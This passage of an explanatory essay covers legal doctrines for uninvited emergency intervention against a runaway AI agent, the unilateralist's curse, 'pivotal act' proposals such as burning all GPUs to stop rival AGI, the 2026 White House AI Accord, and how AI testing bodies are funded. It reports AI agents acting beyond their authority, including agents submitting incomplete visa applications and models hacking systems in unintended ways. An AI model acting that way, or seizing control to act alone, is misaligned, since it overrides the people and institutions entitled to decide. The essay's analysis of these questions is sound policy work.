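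The engineer must also have claimed to be acting for her employer. In *Keighley, Maxsted & Co v Durant* (1901), a merchant paid more for wheat than his partners in the deal had authorised, and bought it in his own name. The partners agreed to the purchase the next day but later backed out. The House of Lords held that they could not ratify the purchase, because the merchant hadn't told the seller he was buying for anyone else.

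Ratification by the person an actor meant to help does not bind the person the actor harmed. In the earlier example, an off-duty engineer guesses a stranger's password to stop his AI agent from corrupting a hospital's records. The hospital may be grateful, but it can't ratify her entry into a server it doesn't own. The stranger could give up his own claim against her, but a prosecutor could still charge her. She might plead necessity, but in 2001 the US Supreme Court called it an open question whether federal courts can recognise that defence when a statute doesn't provide for it.

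**Negotiorum gestio**, Latin for the management of another person's affairs, is a Roman law doctrine that covers people who help without being asked. It survives in the civil codes of Germany, France and many other countries. For example, if a storm tears open a roof while the owner is abroad, a neighbour who repairs it may be able to recover her costs.

Under the German Civil Code, the neighbour can recover her expenses if the repair was in the owner's interest and matched his actual or presumed wishes. She must tell him as soon as she can, and wait for his decision unless waiting would be dangerous. If she was averting an imminent danger to him, she is liable only for damage she causes intentionally or through gross negligence. But if she should have realised that he would object to her help, she must pay for any resulting damage, however careful she was. The French code similarly requires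 that the help was useful and that the owner did not oppose it. If he later approves, French law treats the neighbour as if he had given her a mandate.

Under this doctrine, an owner whose roof needed mending can't avoid paying for the repair just by withholding his approval afterwards. The Roman jurists judged whether help was useful by the circumstances when the helper acted, so a man who propped up a building could recover his costs even if it later burned down. If the repair didn't match the owner's interest and wishes, and he doesn't approve it, he owes at most the value of the benefit he received.

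German law also disregards the owner's objection if the helper performed a duty that the owner owed in the public interest and would not have performed in time. That rule comes closest to the case of a runaway AI agent whose owner is legally bound to stop it. However, the doctrine mainly determines who pays for help, and it would be rash to treat it as permission to enter someone's computer. Common law countries have been less favourable to uninvited helpers. The English judge Lord Justice Bowen wrote in 1886 that "liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs", though both English and American law make exceptions for some emergencies.

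### The unilateralist's curse

Gross's model and these legal doctrines apply to one actor at a time. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that arises only when several people could act. Suppose each of them can take a step that affects everyone, and each will take it only if she honestly believes it would do more good than harm. Whether the step is taken then depends on the person with the highest opinion of it, who is also the person most likely to have overestimated it.

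They compare this to an auction in which the winner pays too much because the highest bid comes from the bidder who most overvalued the item. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported European rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but one person doing so was enough for the animals to destroy large areas of farmland.

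Suppose the true value of an action is −1, so that it does more harm than good. Each actor estimates that value with a normally distributed random error, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and acts if her estimate is above zero. She acts wrongly if she overestimates the value by more than one standard deviation, which has a probability of about 16%.

If N actors err independently, the probability that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is 58% for five actors and 82% for ten. None of them is selfish, reckless or biased, and each would be right 84% of the time, but the group does badly because one actor's mistake is enough for the action to be taken.

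The same numbers show why restraint is fragile. If five developers each have a model that would be harmful to release, all five hold back only 42% of the time (0.84 to the fifth power). One developer can decide for everyone by releasing its model, but not by holding back, because the others can still release theirs.

The problem reverses when everyone must take part. If a beneficial safety measure has a value of +1 and needs all five developers to agree, there is a 58% chance that at least one will wrongly refuse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest UN Security Council vetoes as possible examples. Giving every developer a veto over emergency measures would therefore replace the risk that one developer wrongly acts alone with the risk that one wrongly blocks a beneficial measure.

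These results depend on the action's assumed value and on the actors making independent errors. If the true value were −2, the chance that at least one of five actors would take the action would fall to 11%, so the curse is worst for actions that are harmful but not obviously so. The errors may not be independent, because AI developers use many of the same tests and hire from the same small group of researchers, so they will often be wrong together. If they all made exactly the same error, the probability would be 16% however many of them there were. For five developers who share some of their errors, it would lie between 16% and 58%.

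### Can cautious actors lift the curse?

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest people start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, which may resolve the disagreement. This won't always work, because people who have seen the same evidence can still disagree, and sometimes sharing the information is dangerous.

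An actor can also require a higher estimated value before she acts. Her decision changes the outcome only if everyone else has declined to act, and that should make her suspect that she has overestimated the benefits. In one worked example, where good and bad actions are equally common, Bostrom and colleagues find that the best threshold for acting rises from zero for a single actor to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. If four actors all use the higher threshold, the chance that at least one of them takes the harmful action, which has a value of −1, falls from 50% to about 9%. They lose little by this, because they would still take an action with a value of +1 about 94% of the time. But if only one of the four raises her threshold, the harmful action still happens 42% of the time.

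Gross's model has a similar effect, since an official who risks prison will want a better reason to act than one who risks nothing. The effect disappears if the official expects a pardon.

The third remedy is to leave the decision to the group, or to one person in it. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the risk among five actors from 58% to 16%, and a majority vote would reduce it to about 3%. When a vote is impossible, each actor can try to predict the result. She can also defer to existing laws and institutions if they would prevent the bias. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed, though no statute required it, to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, adopted safety guidelines in February 1975.

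Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. If three developers could release a dangerous model and two favoured releasing it, the majority might still impose a risk that millions of other people would reject. A vote among those able to build the model also excludes people who never tried to build it because they thought it too dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues also concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on this concession to defend people who act alone. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that we may remember the successes better than the failures, or that people in the past may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence.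 Both explanations are plausible but hard to test. Ellsberg's case is easier to explain. Officials with security clearances shared reasons to keep quiet, so a vote among them would have been a poor guide to the public interest.

Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) accepts the mathematics but holds that institutions often control the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if she suspects side effects, because later trials exist to detect them. Armstrong worries more about rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where later checks are weak or missing, and he thought future AI would fit all three categories. Europe and California have since regulated the most capable models, so his worry now applies less to ordinary development. It still applies to emergency action, because someone who acts before asking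 has skipped the checks.

### Pivotal acts

The most extreme proposal for acting alone is a "pivotal act", a single action that would use artificial general intelligence (AGI) to stop anyone else from building an AGI that could destroy humanity. AGI means AI that could match or exceed people at almost any intellectual task.

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it to do something powerful enough to stop others from building a dangerous one. Because computer chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, he expects that five other developers will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one can. In his view, if the leaders all held back, that would only delay the danger. Building a weak, safe system wouldn't help either, because it couldn't stop a less careful rival from building a dangerous one.

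Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it to indicate roughly how powerful such an act would have to be. He gives no example he would endorse because he thinks the public would consider every known pivotal act unacceptable.

Critch (2022), in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that the world must not let unsafe projects continue, but he objects to an AI developer planning to shut the others down by force. He argues that the plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. Rivals who feared sabotage would race harder and take more risks. The developer would need staff willing to attack other people's property, and those staff might also distrust one another. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before someone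 stopped them.

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, still thinks humanity should have ways to disable runaway AI, such as devices that destroy hardware with an electromagnetic pulse. But he doesn't want AI developers to build them. He would have developers demonstrate dangerous capabilities to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help regulate the technology.

One commenter replied that frightening demonstrations had not led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, though such a ban should be much easier than stopping AGI. He thought a single group was far more likely to succeed than the world's governments acting together. Another commenter asked what the group would do the next day, when every government regarded it as an enemy and began rebuilding the chip factories. To make the act last, the group might have to defeat the world's armies and replace its governments.

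In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many states and companies could each carry out part of the change. Some might design the pulse devices and others install them in their own territory. Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Critch's post that this sounds less frightening mainly because it is vague. Somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and decide what to do about countries that refused. That is a fair criticism of the example, but Yudkowsky's reply doesn't address one advantage of involving many institutions, which is that each can refuse to take part if it thinks the others are making a mistake.

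Events since 2022 partly support each side. In June 2026 the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models three days after their release, so a government can act quickly on evidence of danger. But it was dealing with one company in its own country, whereas Yudkowsky's argument requires a halt everywhere.

The unilateralist's curse is especially worrying here because a pivotal act would be irreversible and nobody could rehearse it. The group most likely to go first would be the one most confident that its system was safe. Yudkowsky himself argues that developers must get safety right on the first dangerous attempt and are not on course to do so, which gives strong reason to doubt any group's confidence. He could reply that waiting is fatal too. If he is right, a risky act might be better than none, but the group would be relying on its own estimate of both dangers.

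Later approval could not give a mandate to a group that had disabled every rival and could resist every government. Such a group would also control whether anyone could punish it, and approval from a public that has no power to refuse does not count as a mandate.

### What a claim of emergency should have to show

The engineer who shut down the stranger's agent has a much better case than a group planning a pivotal act, but she should still have to prove that serious harm was imminent and that nobody with authority could act in time. If the company hosting the server had a staffed emergency line, she should have called it. If the danger would have taken days to develop, she may have had time to get a court order.

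She should also have done no more than was needed to stop the harm. Pausing the agent is easier to justify than deleting it, because the owner can restart it if she has misunderstood what it was doing. If other people knew about the agent and chose not to intervene, she should have asked why before overruling them, and required stronger evidence than if she alone had known about it.

Once the agent has stopped, she no longer has a reason to act alone. She should tell the owner, the hospital and the police what she did, including that she guessed a password, and keep records that let them check what she tells them. She must leave any further decisions to people entitled to make them. She can't choose a sympathetic judge, and a panel appointed by her own employer would not be acceptable.

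If the people entitled to judge her refuse to approve what she did, she must accept the penalty. Even if they excuse her, she may owe the owner compensation. An organisation with more money than she has should set some aside for this before it acts.

An emergency also stops being an excuse once it becomes predictable. If a similar agent attacks another hospital a year later, she can't say there was no time to ask, because she had a year to ask for standing permission to intervene.

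## What does a government confer when it endorses voluntary commitments?

A government that endorses a company's voluntary commitments gives the company public recognition and, usually, easier access to officials. Endorsement does not authorise the company to do anything it could not do before, and it does not excuse the company from laws that other people can enforce. The endorsement's legal effect depends mostly on whether another law attaches consequences to the promise.

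The largest recent American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed on 29 September 2026. Despite its name, it covers today's models, because Trump ordered the executive branch that same day to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He called the arrangement corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and "morally binding", according to MeriTalk (2026).

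### Four promises and what they leave open

Each company first promises "robust internal controls", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

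The promise about hacking is the strictest part of the Accord, since it concerns results and not only effort. But "unintended" leaves open whose intention counts. A developer might intend its agent to probe a stranger's website, while liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether access was authorised. The promise to monitor is weaker because it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. A developer could discover that its model helps people make nerve agents, record the finding and sell the model anyway.

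Under the second clause, each company will "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The clause does not specify whom the team reports to or whether it can halt a training run.

The third clause brings in an independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord sets no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own auditor and decide what its controls are intended to do. A filter built to catch only the crudest requests for a biological weapon would pass such an audit if it caught them. The clause also doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

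Finally, each company will designate an independent committee of its board to oversee this work, receive reports from the team and the auditor, and make sure problems are fixed. The text doesn't define "independent". Stock exchange rules do, but mainly by whether a director works for the company or does substantial business with it. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so even a director who meets that definition depends on him for re-election.

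The companies met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports them from a White House statement. The companies must form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum standards for the controls in place by 31 January 2027. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance by the same date, which is a softer promise than the others.

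These dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, because a journalist can ask on 1 January who its auditor is. They are less useful against a company that hires a weak auditor or adopts low standards, and the Accord provides no penalty for either.

The Accord is also missing important signatories. Amazon and Microsoft both train large models and joined an earlier set of White House commitments in 2023, but neither signed the Accord. Crowell & Moring observe that the text refers to companies "training and deploying frontier models". Far more companies deploy such models than train them, and it is unclear whether any of those deployers will adopt the four clauses.

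### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. His deputies are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael of the Department of Defense, and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. The Force has 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter in mid-October, so its report should be due in the first half of February 2027.

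No statute created the Force. A president can tell officials to work together and write a report, but he can't give them the power to inspect or fine companies unless Congress has granted it. The agencies represented on the Force keep their existing powers, so the FTC can still investigate a signatory under the FTC Act, whatever the Force recommends.

Clayton has described the government's role more forcefully. In a 17 October interview reported by MeriTalk, he said Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat". Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. Clayton said the government had told Anthropic to help those affected, patch its systems and prevent it from happening again.

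That was a sensible instruction, and Anthropic had good reason to follow it. But Clayton's authority to demand reports of such incidents from every developer is doubtful. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Yet according to Hindustan Times, the charter asks the Force to examine whether the law should require laboratories to notify the government of breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. The Force would have little reason to study that question if it could already require those reports.

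Hindustan Times also reports that two Democratic members of Congress criticised the initiative. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation, and Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or only publicity. Gottheimer's doubt is hard to assess before the report appears, but Trahan's criticism applies whatever the report contains, because the next president could dissolve the Force in a day.

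Clayton expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue and cites the risk-management models of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve. Dialogue works well in banking, partly because a bank that conceals something from the Federal Reserve faces an examiner with statutory powers, which the Force lacks.

### The June order on review before release

The Accord was the administration's second voluntary scheme of 2026. In June, Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before public release. The terms are less certain, because the fullest account comes from an anonymous blog post, *Artificial intelligence policy* (2026). According to the post, the review takes place up to 30 days before release, and the National Security Agency was told to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities.

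If the tests are classified, a developer whose model does badly may be unable to tell its customers why it has delayed the release, and outside researchers can't check whether the tests are any good. Secrecy keeps the tests from attackers, but it also makes the government's judgement hard to challenge.

In early August, the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers are unhappy about the secrecy that followed. Their complaint is reasonable, because only companies that have seen the rules can plan their next models around them. Access to officials is therefore worth money, and a voluntary scheme can distribute it less fairly than a published regulation would.

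Developers may also find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. Later in June, the government used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI limited the release of one of its own at the administration's request. Any developer considering skipping the review knows about both episodes. This pressure probably produces more cooperation than an invitation alone would, but it leaves developers with little to appeal. If officials only express concern and a company then postpones its launch, a court may find no government decision to review.

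### What endorsement changes in law

Trump's signature did not make the Accord a statute, and it probably isn't a contract either, since the government promised the companies nothing in return. The six companies needed no permission to monitor their own models, and their promises give them no power to make Amazon hire an auditor or to inspect a start-up's servers.

The Accord doesn't give its signatories antitrust immunity. Crowell & Moring warn that their promise to meet regularly to set standards may itself raise antitrust concerns, and consumers are already suing over an alleged agreement to slow down.

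Recognition can still be valuable, but a hospital choosing a supplier learns from it only that the company has made a promise, because nobody had to check the companies' controls before they signed the Accord. The hospital might nevertheless agree with Zuckerberg, who wrote that the Accord "should give people more confidence" that each laboratory's technology will work as intended.

Access to officials doesn't guarantee their goodwill either. Michael, one of Clayton's deputies, wrote the memo that the Department of Defense used to justify declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk.

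A promise that no law required can become enforceable once a company uses it to win customers. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices, which include statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. The FTC also alleged that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code that no law had required it to join.

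In the same way, the FTC could act against a signatory of the Accord that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its controls. It would have more trouble acting against a company with poor controls, because reasonable people disagree about what "robust" means. A company could also publicly leave the Accord, which would protect it against claims about its later conduct.

The first penalty may be small as well. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order against the company and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Google paid so much in 2012 because it was already under an order from the year before. Ferguson's two jobs are another difficulty, since as FTC chairman he might have to decide whether to pursue a company for breaking an arrangement that he helps run.

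California's SB 53 more directly forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks of their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a large developer falsely claimed that its controls under the Accord had stopped every request for help with a biological weapon, California's Attorney General could sue. State laws of this kind, which the White House has tried to displace, may therefore be the easiest way to enforce the promises in a White House document.

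Voluntary commitments can also affect negligence cases against companies that never made them. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge whether a company took reasonable care by looking at what similar companies do. If six leading developers hire outside auditors, a seventh that causes an accident will find it harder to explain why it didn't hire them.

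Common practice is only evidence of reasonable care, and courts can require more. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for lacking working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most tug companies didn't supply them. A developer could likewise follow the Accord and still be negligent. But a negligence claim normally needs an injured person and a defendant able to pay, so it offers little protection against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company responsible.

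### How prosecutors may weigh voluntary controls

On 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's system for preventing and detecting breaches of the law. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's AI task force, said the public is safer when companies "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

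Monitoring and independent testing are also central to the Accord. The announcement doesn't mention the Accord, so a company gets no automatic credit for signing it. But a company that carries out the four clauses should have useful evidence to show a prosecutor.

American law can hold a company criminally responsible for what its employees and agents do, as Baker Botts' *DOJ Releases AI-Related Compliance Guidance* (2024) explains, but prosecutors have discretion. When deciding on charges, they ask whether the company's compliance programme was effective at the time of the offence and whether it is effective now. The Justice Department added questions about AI in September 2024. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Revises Its Evaluation Of Corporate Compliance Policy*, prosecutors were to consider how a company limits deliberate or reckless misuse of AI, including by insiders, and whether it monitors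 the AI it uses. The 2026 guidance therefore builds on an existing practice, though Baker Botts notes that the 2024 version lacked the force of law.

Suppose a developer's employee uses a model to steal a competitor's source code. If the company's team had tested its controls and an auditor had examined them, the company's lawyers can argue that one determined employee evaded a serious programme. If the company signed the Accord but never staffed the team, prosecutors can argue that the programme existed only on paper. The signature could then hurt the company's case, because it shows that the company knew what it should have been doing.

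Good monitoring may also help a company avoid charges. Under a department-wide policy described in National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* (2026), prosecutors decline to charge companies that disclose an offence voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem promptly, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The companies must still give up their profits from the offence and compensate victims. The policy rewards effective monitoring because a company can't disclose an offence it hasn't noticed.

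However, the guidance helps only with crimes, and most careless AI development isn't criminal. If an agent breaks into a website although no employee wanted it to, prosecutors may be unable to prove the intent or knowledge that American computer crime law requires. Clayton told his interviewer that "if your product does that, you are responsible". A court could more easily accept that claim in a civil lawsuit than in a criminal trial.

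### The commitments of 2023 and their record

Seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September (White House, 2023), and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect model weights, help users recognise AI-generated content, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

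The best measurement of how companies followed through is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, which scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

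Wang and colleagues counted only public evidence, so a company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero. The figures therefore measure disclosure better than they measure security. But customers and legislators can't rely on precautions they can't see, and companies can publish some facts about their security, such as whether an outside firm has tested it, without helping thieves.

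The Accord could improve on this record, because an auditor can examine measures that a company has to keep secret. But its reporting arrangements are a step backwards, because the auditor and the internal team report to the company's own board, whereas the 2023 signatories promised to report publicly on their models.

Wildeford, writing early in 2025, thought such commitments were worth having as a trial. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before governments turned them into regulations, and a practice that has worked voluntarily is less likely to backfire as law. California gave this argument some support when it made the largest developers' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. But Wildeford warned that companies can abandon a commitment whenever they like, citing Google, which had just dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance.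 He also doubted that there would be decades to turn good practice into law, as there were in aviation.

### How a statute changes what a signature means

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary too, but the AI Act gives a company's signature legal consequences. Under Article 55, a provider may rely on an approved code to show that it meets its duties on systemic risk until formal European standards are available. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the European Commission that it complies in another adequate way. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine.

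The Code of Practice is also far more specific than the Accord. Signatories to its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model before putting it on the market, and to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model within five days. Under the Accord, companies promise to fix such a breach but not to tell the government about it.

Refusing to sign therefore has a different effect in Europe. Amazon avoided the Accord's promises altogether by staying out of it. A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice, or leaves it, loses a convenient way of proving compliance but keeps the same obligations. Meta refused to sign, so it still has every duty in the AI Act and must now persuade the Commission in some other way that it is fulfilling them. SpaceXAI's predecessor, xAI, signed only the safety chapter, so it gained no help in proving compliance with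 the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

The Code also has a better claim to a public mandate. The European Parliament and the member states' governments had passed the statute that called for a code. Unelected independent experts drafted it after consulting about 1,000 participants, but the Commission had to judge whether the result was adequate and could have written common rules itself if the experts had failed. The companies that signed the Accord had no comparable instructions from Congress.

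Signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. Companies may sign mainly because proving compliance another way would be expensive, which would make the Code less voluntary than it looks. That pressure is easier to defend than that behind the American reviews, because it comes from a published law and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court.

Congress could create a similar link. Crowell & Moring note that the FRONTIER Act contains many of the Accord's principles, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. If Congress required developers to manage catastrophic risks and let them use audited controls as proof, the Accord's signatories could offer the controls they are now building. An official would then have to decide whether those controls were "robust", and a developer that disagreed could challenge the decision in court.

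## How do testing bodies without legal powers obtain authority, money and access?

If Congress let developers offer audited controls as proof of safety, someone would still have to test whether the controls worked. Britain and the United States already have government bodies that test AI models, and several non-profits do similar work, but none can force a developer to cooperate. Ministers or founders create these bodies, legislatures or donors fund them, and developers choose whether to give them access to models.

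Testing bodies can work without special legal powers because testing a model with its developer's consent requires none. Either a ministry or a charity may do it.

### Three testers compared

Britain's AI Security Institute began as a taskforce on advanced AI, for which the government announced £100 million in April 2023. Ministers chose an investor, Ian Hogarth, to lead it and called it the Frontier AI Taskforce. They turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November and gave it its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

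The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 under an executive order from President Biden, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. President Trump repealed the order, but the institute survived because it belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Congress had already told to work on AI standards. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its main job stayed much the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. It has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

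METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It started as a project of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023.

The American centre has the least money of the three. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, though donors may pay that over several years.

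| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Ministers | The Commerce Department, under a presidential order | Private researchers |
| Under what authority | Ministers' general powers and Parliament's yearly votes of money | The statutory powers of its parent agency, NIST | Ordinary charity and contract law |
| Who pays | Taxpayers: roughly $80 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | Taxpayers: $10 million a year | Donors, including the UK institute, and a small contract with the EU's AI Office |
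| What access it has | Models before and after release, by agreement | Models before and after release, by agreement, some without safeguards | Internal models and documents, by agreement; employee-like access at Anthropic |
| What it can compel | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

### Paying for a British body that has no statute

A British minister can hire staff, rent offices and sign contracts much as a private person can, so creating the institute did not require an act of Parliament. But ministers can't spend public money without Parliament's approval. Each year every department presents an Estimate, which limits its spending and describes what the money is for. The House of Commons votes on the Estimates, and a Supply and Appropriation Act gives the votes legal force. The institute's money is part of its department's Estimate.

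These votes give Parliament weak control over any single programme. MPs almost never reject an Estimate, and few would vote down a whole department's budget to change one team in it. Partly for this reason, the Treasury and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee agreed in 1932 that a department's continuing functions should normally rest on specific legislation, especially if they create costs beyond the current year. The Treasury still enforces this convention through its handbook, *Managing Public Money*, although it is not law.

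The handbook allows exceptions for ordinary running costs and for new services that last no more than two years or cost less than about £2 million a year. The 2023 taskforce could have qualified as a temporary service. The institute is now too old and too expensive for that, but much of its work probably fits within the Science and Technology Act 1965, which lets ministers carry out and pay for scientific research. The act does not give ministers the right to inspect an unwilling company's model.

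A statute would therefore strengthen the institute's powers and independence more than its budget. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate to make companies' testing agreements binding and to put the institute at arm's length from ministers. Parliament has not passed such an act, so a future minister could close the institute without asking MPs to repeal a law.

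Inside the department, the main check on spending is the accounting officer, usually its most senior official, who answers personally to Parliament for how the department uses public money. The officer tests whether spending is regular (lawful and within what Parliament approved), proper (up to the standards of conduct Parliament expects), good value for money, and feasible. A plan to buy computers that the institute has too few engineers to run might be lawful but still fail the feasibility test.

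If a proposal fails a test and the minister still wants to go ahead, the accounting officer asks for a written instruction, called a ministerial direction. The officer must then carry out the direction, and the minister becomes responsible for the decision. The officer sends the papers to the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, and the government normally publishes them.

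A minister could direct officials to fund an urgent AI test that they thought wasteful. In June 2015, for example, Richard Heaton, the accounting officer at the Cabinet Office, objected that a £3 million grant to the charity Kids Company would be poor value for money. Two ministers directed him to pay it, and the charity closed in August, within days of receiving the money. The money was lost, but because ministers had given a direction, MPs knew whom to question. A direction can't replace Parliament's approval or give the institute a power that no law gives the minister.

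### From a Budget announcement to a paid invoice

The British government announced an extra £120 million for the institute on 24 October 2026, four days before the Budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Before the institute can spend the money, the Treasury has to add it to the department's spending limits, and the department then has to ask Parliament for it.

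If the institute needs some of the money before the financial year ends in March 2027, the department can include it in a Supplementary Estimate, which Parliament usually approves in February or March. Money for the following year goes into the main Estimate, which Parliament normally approves by July. Between April and July, the department is funded by the Vote on Account, an advance that Parliament has already approved.

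Suppose the institute wants to spend £10 million renting computers to test AI agents. Its staff write a business case explaining why they need the computers and what the alternatives are. Finance officials check that the department can afford it, and the Treasury must also agree if the sum is above what the department may approve alone. The accounting officer, or an official acting for her, then applies the four tests.

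The institute next invites bids under procurement law. The department signs the contract because the institute isn't a separate legal person. Once the supplier delivers the computers and sends an invoice, the department pays with money from the Consolidated Fund, the government's main bank account. The National Audit Office later audits the department's accounts, and the Public Accounts Committee can ask the accounting officer why the computers cost so much or stood idle.

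No step in this process depends on an AI company's goodwill, but the institute still needs a developer to supply a model once the computers are running.

### Why an American agency can't just accept help

The US Constitution forbids spending from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that provides money for stated purposes. Congress appropriated "up to" $10 million for the centre for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The phrase "up to" allows NIST to spend less.

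In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would give the centre its own statute and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said that was too little and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know the right figure. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reported in November that a House bill he co-wrote now included $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Republicans hoped the House would pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January. Even if the bill passes, the centre might not get the money, because an authorisation only permits Congress to appropriate it later.

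Private donors can't easily make up a shortfall in a US government testing body's budget. Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, officials must pay money they receive for the government into the Treasury unless another law lets their agency keep it. The Antideficiency Act forbids agencies to spend more than Congress has provided or to accept voluntary services, except in emergencies involving human life or the protection of property. Government lawyers have long read the ban on voluntary services to allow some unpaid work if the person agrees in writing beforehand never to claim a salary. It is also a crime for a company to top up a government tester's salary to keep him from leaving.

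These rules protect Congress's control over public money, because without them an agency with a rich donor could continue a programme that Congress had refused to fund. The rules also protect an agency's independence, since a centre that relied on OpenAI for half its salaries would find it hard to publish a damaging report on OpenAI.

Congress has made some exceptions. The Commerce Secretary may accept gifts of property that help the department's work. A 1986 law lets federal laboratories make cooperative research and development agreements, under which a laboratory and a company share staff, equipment and knowledge. The company may contribute money, but the laboratory may not pay the company. The laboratory must protect the company's trade secrets, and it can keep some jointly produced results confidential for up to five years.

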